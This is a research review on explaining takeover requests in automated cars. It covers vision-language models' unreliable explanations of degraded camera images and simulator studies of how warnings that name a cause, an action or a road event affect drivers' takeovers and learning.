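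That explanation would falsely reassure a driver at dusk about the side of the road where the camera may miss a pedestrian. However, the model had been asked to explain its driving, not to assess the image. Asking about the image can help. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) found that some models flagged their answers as possibly unreliable when the prompt mentioned image degradation. Without that hint, models often answered from general knowledge about driving.

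*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) offers a likely reason. In the eleven models it examined, the answer depended on both the clarity of the image and the strength of the model's prior expectation. When the image is degraded, the model is more likely to answer according to that expectation. On most roads the lane ahead is usually clear, so a model that can make out little may still report a clear lane.

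Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that when the explanation changed, the planned path shifted about five times as far on average as when it stayed the same. In the dark scenes, using a changed explanation as a warning would have caught 64% of the large path shifts, with false alarms in 13% of the remaining cases. But the test compared each degraded image with its clean original, which a car at dusk does not have. They suggest comparing explanations from successive moments instead, but have not tested this. Even if it works, it would detect a problem without identifying the cause.

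The model also took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre graphics card. A car at 80 km/h travels 180 to 330 metres in that time, and a 10-second time budget could run out before the sentence was ready.

Asking a model how confident it is may not reliably help a car withhold weak explanations. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested five small models in simulated fog. With visibility below 2 metres, the models did no better than guessing when identifying a marked object, yet four of them still gave an average confidence between 61% and 100%. An extra answer option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", worked much better, as the models chose it more often when their accuracy fell. When the option was just "I don't know", one model was slower to start choosing it.

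Darkness may be even harder. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared two small models' stated confidence with the probabilities they assigned to their own words. The probabilities generally revealed errors much better, but the study concludes that neither measure is trustworthy in severe low light.

Larger models trained for driving do not solve the problem either. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the newer Alpamayo 1.5, with glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens. On questions about objects in street scenes, glare reduced Alpamayo's accuracy from 50% to 45%. The paper also scored how well the model's estimated uncertainty separated its wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Alpamayo scored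 52 with clean images and 55 with glare, so its uncertainty was of little use in either case.

### Free text or a fixed list

A misleading question can also lead a free-text system to give a false answer. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) asked a model about short driving videos. One misleading question led it to report a red light in a scene with no traffic light. Another asked why a car was turning left when it was turning right, and the model answered that the car was avoiding an oncoming vehicle, though there was none. Pohland and Tomlin's prompt carries a similar risk, because it assumes that something about the image explains the low confidence. If the monitor raised a false alarm, the language model would probably still give a cause.

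A fixed list prevents invented objects, but the car can still choose the wrong entry. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), Ünal, Dierend and colleagues gave four language models a list of 232 driving conditions and asked which ones an image showed. The best model found the labelled condition in 73% of images. For weather, the three best models did so in 69% to 77%. GPT-4o found the labelled condition in 40% of images when given a plain list, and in 73% when five separate prompts each covered one kind of condition and set out steps for reasoning about it.

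Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a car to rely on while driving. The figure may overstate how often a warning would be right at dusk, since most of the images showed daytime scenes. Each image also had only one label, so the researchers could not count how often a model's output included a condition that was absent.

A safer design would use measurements to select the phrase from a list, with no language model involved during the drive. For the car at dusk, "low light on the left" would be available only if the region-brightening test had confirmed it. "Thick fog" would need its own measurement, such as an estimate of visibility. If no phrase qualified, the warning would be only "take over". Atakishiyev and colleagues likewise argue that it is better to give no explanation than a convincing but fictitious one.

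With a fixed list, the words are ready at once, and engineers can test every phrase before the car goes on sale. They can count how often "low light on the left" is true when the car gives it as a reason, and drop the phrase if it is wrong too often. Inverted reasons, such as "too dark" for a scene that is too bright, are also unlikely because a brightness measurement distinguishes dark from bright directly. Testing matters because drivers cannot easily check the reason by looking. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) found only a weak match between the images that models are uncertain about and those that people disagree about.

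The main drawback of a list is its gaps. A car with entries for darkness, fog and glare has no warning for smoke, and might report it as fog. Some conditions are also hard to tell apart, and Jia and colleagues merged underexposure and weakened contrast into one category because they look alike. When the measurements cannot separate two causes, a broader phrase such as "poor camera image on the left" would be more accurate.

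Language models could help fill the gaps when there is time. Ünal and colleagues recommend using them offline, where people can correct the models' mistakes. For example, a manufacturer could have a model describe recorded images from alerts that matched no entry. If many descriptions mentioned smoke, engineers could develop a measurement for it, test it and add a phrase for it to the list.

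## What naming the cause changes in the seconds after an alert

Even if the car at dusk plays a tested phrase for low light at the right moment, the driver may take over no faster and no better than after a simple tone. Several experiments comparing bare alerts with more informative ones have produced conflicting results. Drivers given a reason took over faster in some experiments and more slowly in another, and elsewhere the reason made no measurable difference.

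Most of this evidence concerns road events or actions. In three of the experiments, the warning named an input condition, which was always fog. One of these, Matsuo and colleagues' experiment with fog and curves, is mainly about what drivers learn over repeated drives. No experiment used a warning that named a broken or blocked sensor, and none measured a takeover after a warning about darkness.

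### How long a takeover takes

Takeover times vary so widely that an experiment can detect the benefit of better warning wording only if it is large. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeovers from earlier studies. The average time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

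Heavy traffic alone can add almost a second. In one study in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less, between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. A minority of drivers take far longer than the average, so an experiment that compares only averages may miss how a warning affects them.

These times end at the driver's first control input, when the driver may still know little about the road. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which drivers needed 7 to 8 seconds to confirm a takeover and 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and instruments. It also cites a study in which drivers needed about 40 seconds to regain stable control. Knowing the reason for the alert could therefore help a driver well after the first control input.

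### Warnings that named fog

The experiment that comes closest to testing a warning about poor camera images is in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2025). Fifty-four people, mostly students, sat in a driving simulator and tapped numbers in order. Coloured light in the cabin turned from green to yellow to red as the car's uncertainty rose. Half of the experimental groups also saw a line of text whenever the light was red. In dense fog, the text was "Dense fog area, visibility too low". When the car detected a stopped vehicle 33 metres ahead, it issued an alert that gave the driver 3 seconds to take over.

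Drivers who had seen the text took over sooner (p = 0.007, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 1,000 if the text had no effect). Their minimum time to collision was also longer, and they did not brake significantly harder than the others. But they kept their lane less steadily and rated the car as less useful and less acceptable. The text did not make them spend more time looking at the road.

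This result is encouraging for warnings that name the cause, but the text appeared when the light turned red, before the takeover alert, and some drivers who read it intervened before the alert. The text may have helped only by getting drivers' attention early, in which case "Please watch the road" might have worked as well. No group saw a neutral sentence at the same moment, so the experiment cannot show whether naming the cause made a difference. The text also named the fog, not the stopped car the driver had to avoid.

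The analysis of takeovers used 84 observations from 54 people, so it seems to have treated two takeovers by the same person as independent. This can make a weak effect look more certain than it is. The difference in lane keeping (p = 0.047) is the most doubtful result.

Three seconds is also less than the 5 to 15 seconds researchers recommend. *Multimodal Takeover Request Displays for Semi-automated Vehicles*, a simulator study with 24 participants, found that drivers reacted fastest with a 3-second lead time but had a high workload and made unsafe manoeuvres. They did better with 7 seconds. Huang and colleagues' result may therefore not apply to a car that gives its driver 10 seconds. Their simulation included an unlit road at night, the event most like the dusk example, but the car handled it without a takeover request.

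An earlier experiment by Walch and others found the opposite effect on speed. Drivers who received the alert "Fog" took longer to take over but felt more comfortable, according to *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021). A slower takeover can be a better one if the driver uses the time to look around. Both experiments gave the information about fog before the call to take over, so the order does not explain why the effects on speed differed. The stopped car and the 3-second limit may have hurried Huang and colleagues' drivers.

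### Warnings that named a road event

In a simulator study by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors*, naming an accident seemed to save drivers almost a second. The 31 young drivers approached a crash on an otherwise empty road in clear daylight, with 7 seconds to respond and no other task. Each person drove the route four times, with a different message each time. Two messages named the accident: "An accident ahead, slowing down = fewer collisions" and a version that replaced the promise with a threat, "not slowing down = more collisions". The other two gave only the advice.

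All four messages named an action, and two also named a road event, an accident. Naming the accident cut takeover time by an estimated 0.88 seconds. When the message was worded as a promise, the time fell from about 2.5 to 1.7 seconds. Drivers also preferred the messages that named the accident. Wording the advice as a promise or a threat did not affect takeover time, but the threats irritated drivers more.

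The comparison has a serious flaw. When a message did not mention the accident, the experimenter pressed the brake to imitate a car slowing down by itself, and the paper describes this braking only for those drives. A driver whose car is already slowing has less reason to hurry, so the braking could account for some or all of the 0.88 seconds.

Colley and colleagues tested understanding rather than speed. They showed 225 people online a one-minute video of an automated car approaching roadworks on a highway. The request to take over came 50 seconds into the video, with 11 seconds left. One group saw no alert. The other eight each received one of four levels of information on the screen with a warning sound, and four of these groups also heard speech. At the lowest level, the speech was "Please take over control". The next level added "Roadwork ahead". The top two levels also gave the distance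 and the speed limit, and the highest highlighted objects in the scene.

Afterwards the participants answered four questions: how many people were at the roadworks, what the speed limit was, whether the car had overtaken a truck, and what colour the vehicle ahead was. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

| Content of the alert | Screen | Screen and speech |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 1.72 | – |
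| Request only | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Request and reason | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Reason, distance and speed limit | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| The same, with objects highlighted | 1.72 | 1.84 |

Adding the reason to the request changed almost nothing, and people who received no alert did as well as most of those who received the fullest information. The apparent benefit of more detail is uncertain because the fuller alerts included the speed limit, which participants were also asked about. They could have remembered it from the alert without looking at the road.

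Colley and colleagues conclude that it is enough to tell the driver to take over. Their experiment supports this for people who are already watching, since they asked everyone to follow the journey attentively and nobody had to drive. A person looking up from a phone might benefit more from "Roadwork ahead". The questions also have little to do with the reason for the takeover, since someone can understand that roadworks are blocking a lane without knowing the colour of the next car.

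Other work suggests that naming the event does improve awareness. Wright, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Effective cues for accelerating young drivers' time to transfer control*, cite research in which a specific cue such as "crosswalk ahead" increased drivers' situation awareness compared with "take over control". They examined how this awareness affects the takeover.

More specific alerts do not always help, even when they point to different dangers. *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance* (Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues, 2007) tested 40 people who drove a simulated car manually while doing occasional sums on a screen. Half of them heard the same master alarm for every danger. The others heard a different sound for each of four dangers: a collision ahead, a vehicle approaching fast from behind, a drift out of the lane to the left, and a drift to the right.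 The sound for a drift was a rumble strip on the matching side.

Drivers responded in 1.079 seconds with the master alarm and 1.078 seconds with the specific alarms, and were equally accurate with both. A shortage of participants doesn't fully explain this, because the experiment had an estimated 83% chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers assumed. A specific alarm saves the driver from searching for the danger but requires remembering what the sound means, and these effects may have cancelled out. Words would avoid the memory problem but take longer than a sound the driver recognises immediately.

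### A reason or an earlier warning

Huang and colleagues' text could have helped because it explained the situation or because it came early. Wiehr and colleagues varied these separately. Their 23 participants played a number game on a tablet in a simulated car that was approaching roadworks, with another vehicle behaving dangerously nearby. Everyone experienced four versions of the request:

- A beep came 15 seconds before the car reached the roadworks.
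- A spoken notice came 30 seconds before the roadworks, asking the driver to watch the road and announcing a request in 15 seconds. The beep followed.
- The beep came 15 seconds before the roadworks, followed by a spoken explanation. One explanation began "Be alert to the erratic red car ahead" and described the car's recent lane changes.
- The explanation came 30 seconds before the roadworks, and the beep followed.

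The explanation named a road event, in this case another driver's behaviour. Participants ranked the versions from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and the average ranks show how much each component mattered to them.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beep with no earlier notice | 3.61 | 2.83 |
| Earlier notice | 1.87 | 1.70 |

People mostly wanted more time. A notice 15 seconds earlier improved the rank by 1.74 places without an explanation and by 1.13 with one. Adding an explanation improved it by 0.78 places when there was no earlier notice and by only 0.17 when there was, and neither effect of the explanation was statistically significant.

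Participants also felt least rushed with the early notice that gave no reason. It scored 2.48 for time pressure, compared with 5.35 for the early explanation and 6.57 for the beep alone. Eight people complained that the early explanation was too long or contained too much information. Another participant understood the beep but forgot to take over after the explanation.

These are opinions from a small group. The researchers had planned for 48 participants before the pandemic closed their university, and they report no takeover times. The result still matters for visual conditions because a car may not be able to warn the driver 15 seconds before sudden glare. When it can give that much notice, as with gradually thickening fog, a plain early request to watch the road might give drivers most of what they want.

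### Announcing an action

An alert can also announce an action by the car or tell the driver to take one. A driver told that the car is braking can only wait, whereas "change to the left lane" gives them a task.

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested announcements about automatic braking. In their simulator, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, and the car braked automatically when something such as a jaywalker appeared. About a second before braking, it played "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead", or "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". A fourth group heard nothing. The researchers called the car's action the "how" and the obstacle, which is a road event, the "why". The study included no takeover requests, so it provides no direct evidence about takeover time.

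Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" drove off the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. This was the only one of six safety measures that differed between the groups. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only about the car's action encouraged people to leave the driving to the car. Drivers were steadiest with the combined message, but it also produced the most negative feelings, and drivers preferred to hear just the reason.

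The "why" message, "Obstacle ahead", improved lane keeping only for drivers who also heard "Car is braking". It made no difference for drivers who did not hear that. The reason seems to have offset the harm that "Car is braking" did to lane keeping. Later papers sometimes overstate this result. For example, *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) reports that the "why" message improved performance.

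In 2021, Du and others made a similar comparison for Level 3 takeovers, using messages that gave the reason for the request ("why"), the car's next action ("what will"), or both. According to Avetisyan and colleagues, drivers found the system easier to use and more useful when they were told what the car would do, with or without the reason. *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design* (Xie and Yuan, 2024) adds that the reason alone lowered perceived usefulness and that the combination scored highest.

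These ratings differ from those of Koo and colleagues' drivers, who preferred the reason alone, probably because the drivers had different roles. People who are already driving feel the car brake and don't need to be told, whereas people who have not been driving don't know what the car will do while they get ready to take over. Ratings can't show whether drivers then took over better, and Avetisyan and colleagues point out that there was still no direct evidence that this kind of information improved situation awareness.

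The evidence is better for naming the driver's action than for naming the cause. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, showed 45 people videos of a car on a road. An informative cue indicated whether the coming task was a lane change or a speed change, while an uninformative cue did not. A second signal then gave the exact manoeuvre, and participants pressed a button. They took 585 milliseconds to respond when the cue was informative and 628 when it was not, with no significant difference in errors.

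In half of the trials, participants first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, to simulate an interruption such as a phone ringing. This reduced the benefit of the informative cue from 50 to 37 milliseconds. The cue also slowed people's answers to the word task, perhaps because they were preparing for the manoeuvre, but this matters little in a car, where the takeover should come first. A 43-millisecond benefit is small, since a car at 80 km/h travels only about one metre in that time, and pressing a button is much simpler than regaining control of a car.

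Xie and Yuan found larger savings in a simulator with 20 drivers. The car approached roadworks on a highway and issued the spoken alert "please take over immediately" when a collision was less than 6 seconds away. The dashboard showed basic information about traffic and the car's status, alone, with an explanation of the hazard, or with both an explanation and a recommended action.

| Dashboard content | Average reaction time | Successful takeovers |
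|---|---|---|
| Basic information | 5.0 s | 60% |
| With the hazard explained | 4.5 s | 80% |
| With a recommended action as well | 4.2 s | 90% |

Explaining the hazard saved half a second, and adding the recommendation saved another 0.3 seconds. The recommendation mainly helped drivers with less than five years' experience. With 20 drivers, however, the increase from 80% to 90% is only two people. Each driver tried all three versions in turn, and the paper does not mention varying the order, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

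Pointing at a hazard without suggesting a response can cause mistakes. Xie and Yuan describe an experiment by Eriksson and others in which a display highlighted obstacles with a sphere. The sphere did not improve drivers' decisions and led to more unnecessary braking. A warning about low light carries the same risk because it also suggests no response.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in what the warning named, whether the driver could see it without being told, how much time was left, and what was measured.

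| Study | What the extra information named | Could the driver see it? | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Input condition (fog) | Yes, but the fog could hide the stopped car | 3 s after the alert |
| Zhang and colleagues | Road event (accident) | Yes | 7 s |
| Colley and colleagues | Road event (roadworks) | Yes | 11 s |
| Wiehr and colleagues | Road event (another driver's behaviour) | Yes | 15 or 30 s |
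| Koo and colleagues | Road event and the car's action | Yes, once it appeared | About 1 s before braking |
| Xie and Yuan | Road event, then the driver's action | Yes | Under 6 s |
| Berger and colleagues | The driver's action | Not until the second signal | No fixed budget |
| Cummings and colleagues | Type of danger | Yes, sometimes only in the mirror | Alarm lasted up to 4 s |

When the cause is in plain view, drivers can see it without being told, which may be why naming roadworks and using specific collision alarms added so little. Drivers can't tell from a glance at a dark roadside whether the camera is affected, so naming low light would probably help more than naming roadworks. It might not, though, because drivers also have to know what to do with the information.

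Unlike "An accident ahead", the message "Low light on the left" does not imply an action. The results for recommended actions suggest that "I may miss people on the left, take over" could be more useful, because it tells the driver what to look for.

A driver with only a few seconds could benefit most from knowing where to look, but has the least time to listen. With 15 or 30 seconds, there is time to hear an explanation, but the driver can also work out the situation without one. If naming the cause helps, it probably helps most between these extremes, when the warning is a short phrase and the driver has enough time to use it. The experiments used tasks too different for a comparison to show where this range begins or ends.

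Some of the disagreement disappears when drivers' behaviour is considered separately from their opinions. In Huang and colleagues' study, drivers responded sooner with the explanation but liked the car less. In Koo and colleagues' study, drivers stayed on the road best with the message that made them feel worst. By contrast, drivers in *Integrating Intelligent Driver Warning Systems* (Tijerina, Ho and colleagues, 2006), an earlier report by members of the collision-alarm team, preferred the distinct alarms but performed no better with them.

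### The price of a longer message

At 80 km/h, a vehicle travels 222 metres in a 10-second time budget. It covers 44 of those metres during a two-second message and 89 during a four-second one, so a driver who waits for the message to end before acting has less distance left after the longer one.

Colley and colleagues describe a study by Kutchek and Jeon in which a few participants waited for the warning sound to finish before taking over, and crashed in the simulation. The next table shows how waiting would affect a driver who needs the average 2.72 seconds to make a first control input.

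| When the driver starts to respond | Distance left after a 2-second message | Distance left after a 4-second message |
|---|---|---|
| At the first sound | 162 m | 162 m |
| When the message ends | 117 m | 73 m |

The length of the message doesn't delay the first input if the driver starts responding at the first sound. Drivers who already know that the sound means "take over" can move their hands to the wheel and their eyes to the road while the words are still playing. They have to wait if they need the end of the sentence to know what to do, for example because the recommended action comes last.

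Wiehr and colleagues' explanation of the erratic car was too long for a takeover warning. It has 35 words in English translation and would last 14 seconds at 150 words a minute. The beep came 15 seconds before the roadworks, and the instruction to take over came in the explanation's final sentence. Participants knew that the beep was the real request, but anyone who waited for the explanation to end would have had about one second left.

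The low-light warning is short enough to avoid this problem. At the same speaking rate, "Low light on the left" takes 2 seconds, less than the average driver needs to make a first input. If a familiar tone starts the response and the words follow immediately, the driver could hear where to look before steering or braking. But the full warning, "Low light on the left, take over", lasts 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for "Take over". A driver who waits for the last word loses the same 44 metres, so the longer warning helps that driver only if knowing about the darkness is more useful than having two more seconds to respond.

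## What drivers learn when causes are named repeatedly

A warning can still be useful after the takeover. A driver who takes the same half-lit road home all winter may hear "Low light on the left" dozens of times, and may learn which places and times of day are too dark for the camera. This knowledge would matter most on an evening when the monitor fails and no takeover request comes. A Level 3 driver has no duty to watch for such a failure, but one who half expects it has a better chance of reacting in time.

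The most direct evidence on this kind of learning comes from Matsuo and colleagues, who simulated a car that could not handle thick fog or sharp curves.

### Fourteen drives through fog and curves

Their 45 participants were 22 to 28 years old and had never used automated driving. Everyone first read a manual that gave both limits, a 230-metre radius for curves and 40 metres of visibility for fog. The manual also listed conditions that never came up in the experiment, such as icy roads and tunnel entrances, so that the two real limits would not stand out. Each participant then joined one of three groups of 15, which heard different requests:

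- The bare-alert group heard "Take over! Take over!", which lasted 2 seconds.
- The named-cause group heard "Thick fog, take over!" or "Sharp curve, take over!", spoken twice in 4 seconds.
- The explanation group heard the same 4-second request and, later, a reason explanation.

Drivers switched the automation back on about 35 seconds after taking over. The reason explanation started 5 seconds later and lasted 10 seconds. After a fog request, it told the driver that the system has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles "when it is impossible to see more than 40 m ahead". After a curve request, it gave the 230-metre limit.

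The first nine drives combined fog with a curve, so drivers could see two possible causes. Thin fog on a sharp curve triggered a request because of the curve, and thick fog on a slight curve triggered one because of the fog. Thin fog on a slight curve triggered no request. The next four drives each had only fog or only a curve. Over the 13 drives, each driver received four requests caused by fog and four caused by curves, and completed five drives without a request.

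In the fourteenth drive, the car approached a sharp curve in clear air, and the request did not come. The automation switched off at the curve, and the car would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later unless the driver stepped in. Afterwards, the participants took a written test that listed the conditions of the 13 earlier drives and asked whether the system could drive the car in each. Each correct answer earned one point.

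The team had already run two smaller versions of the experiment. *Enhancing the Driver's Comprehension of ADS's System Limitations* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the bare alert with the named cause. A revised version of that paper compared the bare alert with the named cause plus the explanation.

| Experiment | What drivers heard | Drivers | Median test score (of 13) | Crashed in the final drive |
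|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | Bare alert | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| | Named cause | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Second pilot | Bare alert | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| | Named cause and explanation | 10 | 13 | 1 |
| Main experiment | Bare alert | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| | Named cause | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| | Named cause and explanation | 15 | 13 | 1 |

### Understanding a limit and acting on it

In the main experiment, naming the cause improved the test scores (p = 0.047), and adding the explanation improved them again (p = 0.017). The extra speech did not increase the drivers' workload (p = 0.427).

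The bare-alert group's median of 9 points is consistent with drivers misunderstanding one condition. A driver who understood curves perfectly but believed that any fog, however thin, stopped the system would score exactly 9, as would a driver who understood fog but believed that any curve stopped it. A bare alert on a foggy curve corrects neither belief, but "Sharp curve, take over!" names the curve as the cause, so after a few such requests the driver can work out that thin fog doesn't stop the system.

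Drivers learned a good deal about the system from hearing the cause named, but this barely changed what they did when the final request did not come. In the bare-alert group, 4 of the 15 drivers took over before the automation switched off, compared with 5 in the named-cause group and 12 in the explanation group, which had also heard the limit explained.

The evidence that the explanation itself made the difference is weaker. Drivers in the explanation group took over significantly earlier than those who heard the bare alert (p = 0.005), but not significantly earlier than the named-cause group (p = 0.070), which is the comparison that isolates the explanation. Matsuo and colleagues compared crashes across all three groups together and found a difference (p = 0.044). The same test on pairs of groups gives p = 0.035 for 7 crashes against 1 and p = 0.08 for 6 against 1, before correcting for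 multiple comparisons. In the second pilot, the difference in crashes (5 against 1) was not significant (p = 0.141), although the explanation group again took over earlier (p = 0.009).

All three experiments support the same conclusion, but they used the same laboratory, simulator and sequence of drives, so they are weaker evidence than a replication elsewhere would be. There is good evidence that the cause and the explanation together prepare drivers better than an alert alone. The evidence also suggests, but less firmly, that the explanation is what changes behaviour.

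Repetition alone, rather than the content of the explanation, could have helped drivers, because the explanation group heard 14 seconds of speech about each takeover and the named-cause group heard 4. A fourth group that heard "That was thick fog" after each takeover, with no mention of the 40-metre limit, would show whether drivers had used the limit or only the reminder.

Across all 45 drivers, those with higher test scores tended to take over earlier, though the correlation was modest (0.35). Matsuo and colleagues caution that driving skill or trust in the system could explain it.

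### How much the drivers learned about fog

The experiment gives much better evidence about curves than about fog. The final drive tested only a curve, and a road sign showed how sharp it was. The curve also had the same 150-metre radius as the one that had triggered a request in the tenth drive. A driver could therefore recognise the danger from the sign or from memory, whereas real roads have no sign to show that fog has cut visibility to 39 metres.

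Only the written test measured what the drivers knew about fog, and it was easier than it looks. The sheet described each drive with phrases such as "Thick fog (visibility range < 40 m)" and "Slight curve (R = 290 m)". A driver who answered "no" wherever the word "thick" or "sharp" appeared would get all 13 questions right, and two of the groups had heard those words in their warnings. A perfect score shows that a driver had learned which conditions mattered, but the test did not require anyone to look through a windscreen and judge whether the fog was too thick.

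The bare-alert drivers had read both limits in the manual that same day and still typically got four questions wrong, so the repeated warnings that named a cause taught drivers something the manual had not. But the warning "Thick fog" does not give the number 40, so a driver who never opened the manual might learn less from it than these participants did.

The participants also had nothing else to do while the car drove, so they were free to watch the road. To learn how thick fog must be to trigger a request, a driver needs to see the thin fog that doesn't trigger one as well as the thick fog that does. A driver who spends the journey watching a film will remember the alerts but miss the harmless fog in between, and may conclude that all fog is a problem.

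All groups had the drives in the same order, so the order alone cannot explain the differences between groups. It may have enlarged them, however, because the nine ambiguous drives came first, and naming the cause is most informative in those drives. In the first pilot, drivers who heard the cause reported less hesitation during the ambiguous drives (p = 0.031), but the difference was no longer significant in the simpler ones. This is only weak evidence, because it was one of 20 comparisons of questionnaire answers in that pilot, four of which were significant without correction for multiple comparisons.

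The participants were young, and each attended one two-hour session. The test came straight after the last drive, so the results do not show what they would remember a month later.

### Explanations after the event

In a 2018 simulator experiment by Körber and others, 40 people each went through three takeovers, with causes that ranged from obvious to obscure. The half who heard explanations afterwards felt that they understood the system better, but they did not trust the car more or find it more acceptable.

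According to Matsuo and colleagues, those explanations covered the cause and effect of the request but not the system limit behind it. "There were roadworks ahead" helps a driver make sense of what has just happened, while "The system cannot follow a lane that cones have closed" also applies to the next set of roadworks. Nobody tested whether the participants had learned the more general lesson.

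The first fog pilot suggests why drivers' sense of understanding is a poor guide to what they know. After the ambiguous drives, participants with and without named causes gave similar ratings for how easy the system's limits were to understand (p = 0.267), but their scores on the written test at the end differed by four points. The lower-scoring drivers had apparently not noticed that they knew less when they gave those ratings. Their ratings fell behind only in the simpler drives that followed.

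The explanations also came earlier than in the fog experiment. Fourteen seconds after a request, many drivers are still regaining steady control, and a spoken explanation competes with the road for their attention. Waiting until the driver switches the automation back on avoids this, because by then the car is driving again. But some drivers won't switch it back on. A commuter who takes over on a dark road and drives the last two kilometres home by hand would never hear the explanation unless the car saved it for the next journey.

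### Teaching the limits beforehand

A driver could instead learn the limits before the first journey. In *How Does Explanation-Based Knowledge Influence Driver Take-Over in Conditional Driving Automation?*, Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2021) gave 100 people with no experience of automated driving one of five levels of instruction. The lowest level did not mention takeovers, and the highest described every situation that would require one. Describing typical situations helped most, raising the share of successful takeovers from 55% to 95%. Drivers who were told what a takeover request is responded to their first one in 3.62 seconds, compared with 5.48 seconds for those who were not. Drivers who had learned a few typical situations did better than those who had learned the full list, even in situations they had not been told about.

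In *Effects of explanation-based knowledge regarding system functions and driver's roles*, Zhou, Kamijo and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a test track with 32 younger drivers and 24 older ones, whose average age was 71. All of them had another task to do while the car drove. The better-informed drivers succeeded more often at every one of the nine or ten requests. This is stronger evidence than the fog experiments that knowing the limits helps ordinary drivers in real cars. But the better-informed groups had learned about both the alerts and the situations, so the study does not separate the effects of the two.

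Accounts differ on how long such knowledge lasts. Matsuo and colleagues cite the 100-driver study as evidence that drivers easily forget what they have read after a few requests. Zhou and colleagues write more mildly that the effect "dwindles but does not vanish". In Itoh's 2017 slides on what appears to be the same experiment, *Effects of system information on drivers' behavior in transition*, several of the less informed groups improved as they met more takeovers. This improvement could shrink the advantage of having read the instructions even if nobody forgot anything.

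Clearer evidence of forgetting comes from a study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had 15 people read the owner's manual and then drive the same route on real roads ten times in two months. Learning was fast at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours at the wheel. But the drivers tended to forget limits of the system that they never ran into, so Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of them from time to time.

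General habits may last longer than knowledge of particular limits. In *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Yao (2021) trained drivers to stay calm when they received a takeover request, look around carefully and only then take over. The drivers steered less sharply in later takeovers and generally maintained their performance for a week.

Reason explanations have an advantage here because they appear again each time the car reaches a limit, but they remind the driver only of limits the car has reached. Someone who buys a car in spring might not drive on a half-dark road until October, long after forgetting the manual, and would need the reminder before then.

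### Experience without a named cause

Drivers might also learn the limits just by using the car. A thesis on adaptive cruise control, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, found that even drivers who started with a wrong idea of the system moved towards a realistic one. But it concluded that trial and error without any information was not enough, because unexpected limits steadily reduced drivers' trust and acceptance.

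Alerts that don't name a cause seem to add little to what drivers learn. Manser, Campbell and colleagues tested such an alert in a simulator study, *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*. Half of the 48 participants saw an icon turn yellow and heard two beeps whenever the system reached a limitation, such as faded lane markings or a motorcycle ahead. The researchers reported that after four drives, people understood a simulated Level 4 system better than a Level 3 one, but they reported no benefit from the yellow icon.

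The fog experiments help explain this. Eight requests in 13 drives are far more than most drivers would get in a month, yet the bare-alert group still confused the causes. Experience corrects a mistaken belief only if the driver can tell what caused the request, which is difficult when fog and a curve, or darkness and rain, occur together.

### A threshold for "too dark on the left"

At dusk, the driver would need to learn that darkness affects the camera, that it can affect only one side of the scene, and how dark is too dark. Repeating "Low light on the left" should teach the first, but it could mislead the driver about the second. A driver who always hears "left" because all the street lamps on the way home are on the right may decide that the car has a faulty left camera and that the right side is always safe. A reason explanation could prevent this: "The car asked you to take over because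 its camera can miss people on an unlit roadside, even when the other side is lit." At an ordinary speaking rate, this takes about 10 seconds, as long as the explanations in the fog experiment.

The third is the hardest, and giving drivers a number would not help. They can at least picture a distance of 40 metres. In the fog experiment, the car ahead stayed more than 50 metres away, so thick fog would have hidden it, and drivers could have used the rule "take over if you can't see the car in front". They have no similar test for brightness, because people can't reliably judge by eye what the camera can make out.

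In a later experiment in Itoh's slides, some drivers learned the system's limits through descriptions of its functions, for example that it cannot control the car if it cannot see the lane. Others learned them as scenes, such as bad weather. Itoh concluded that ordinary drivers find it hard to tell from a description of functions when they will have to step in, and that instructions should describe concrete scenes.

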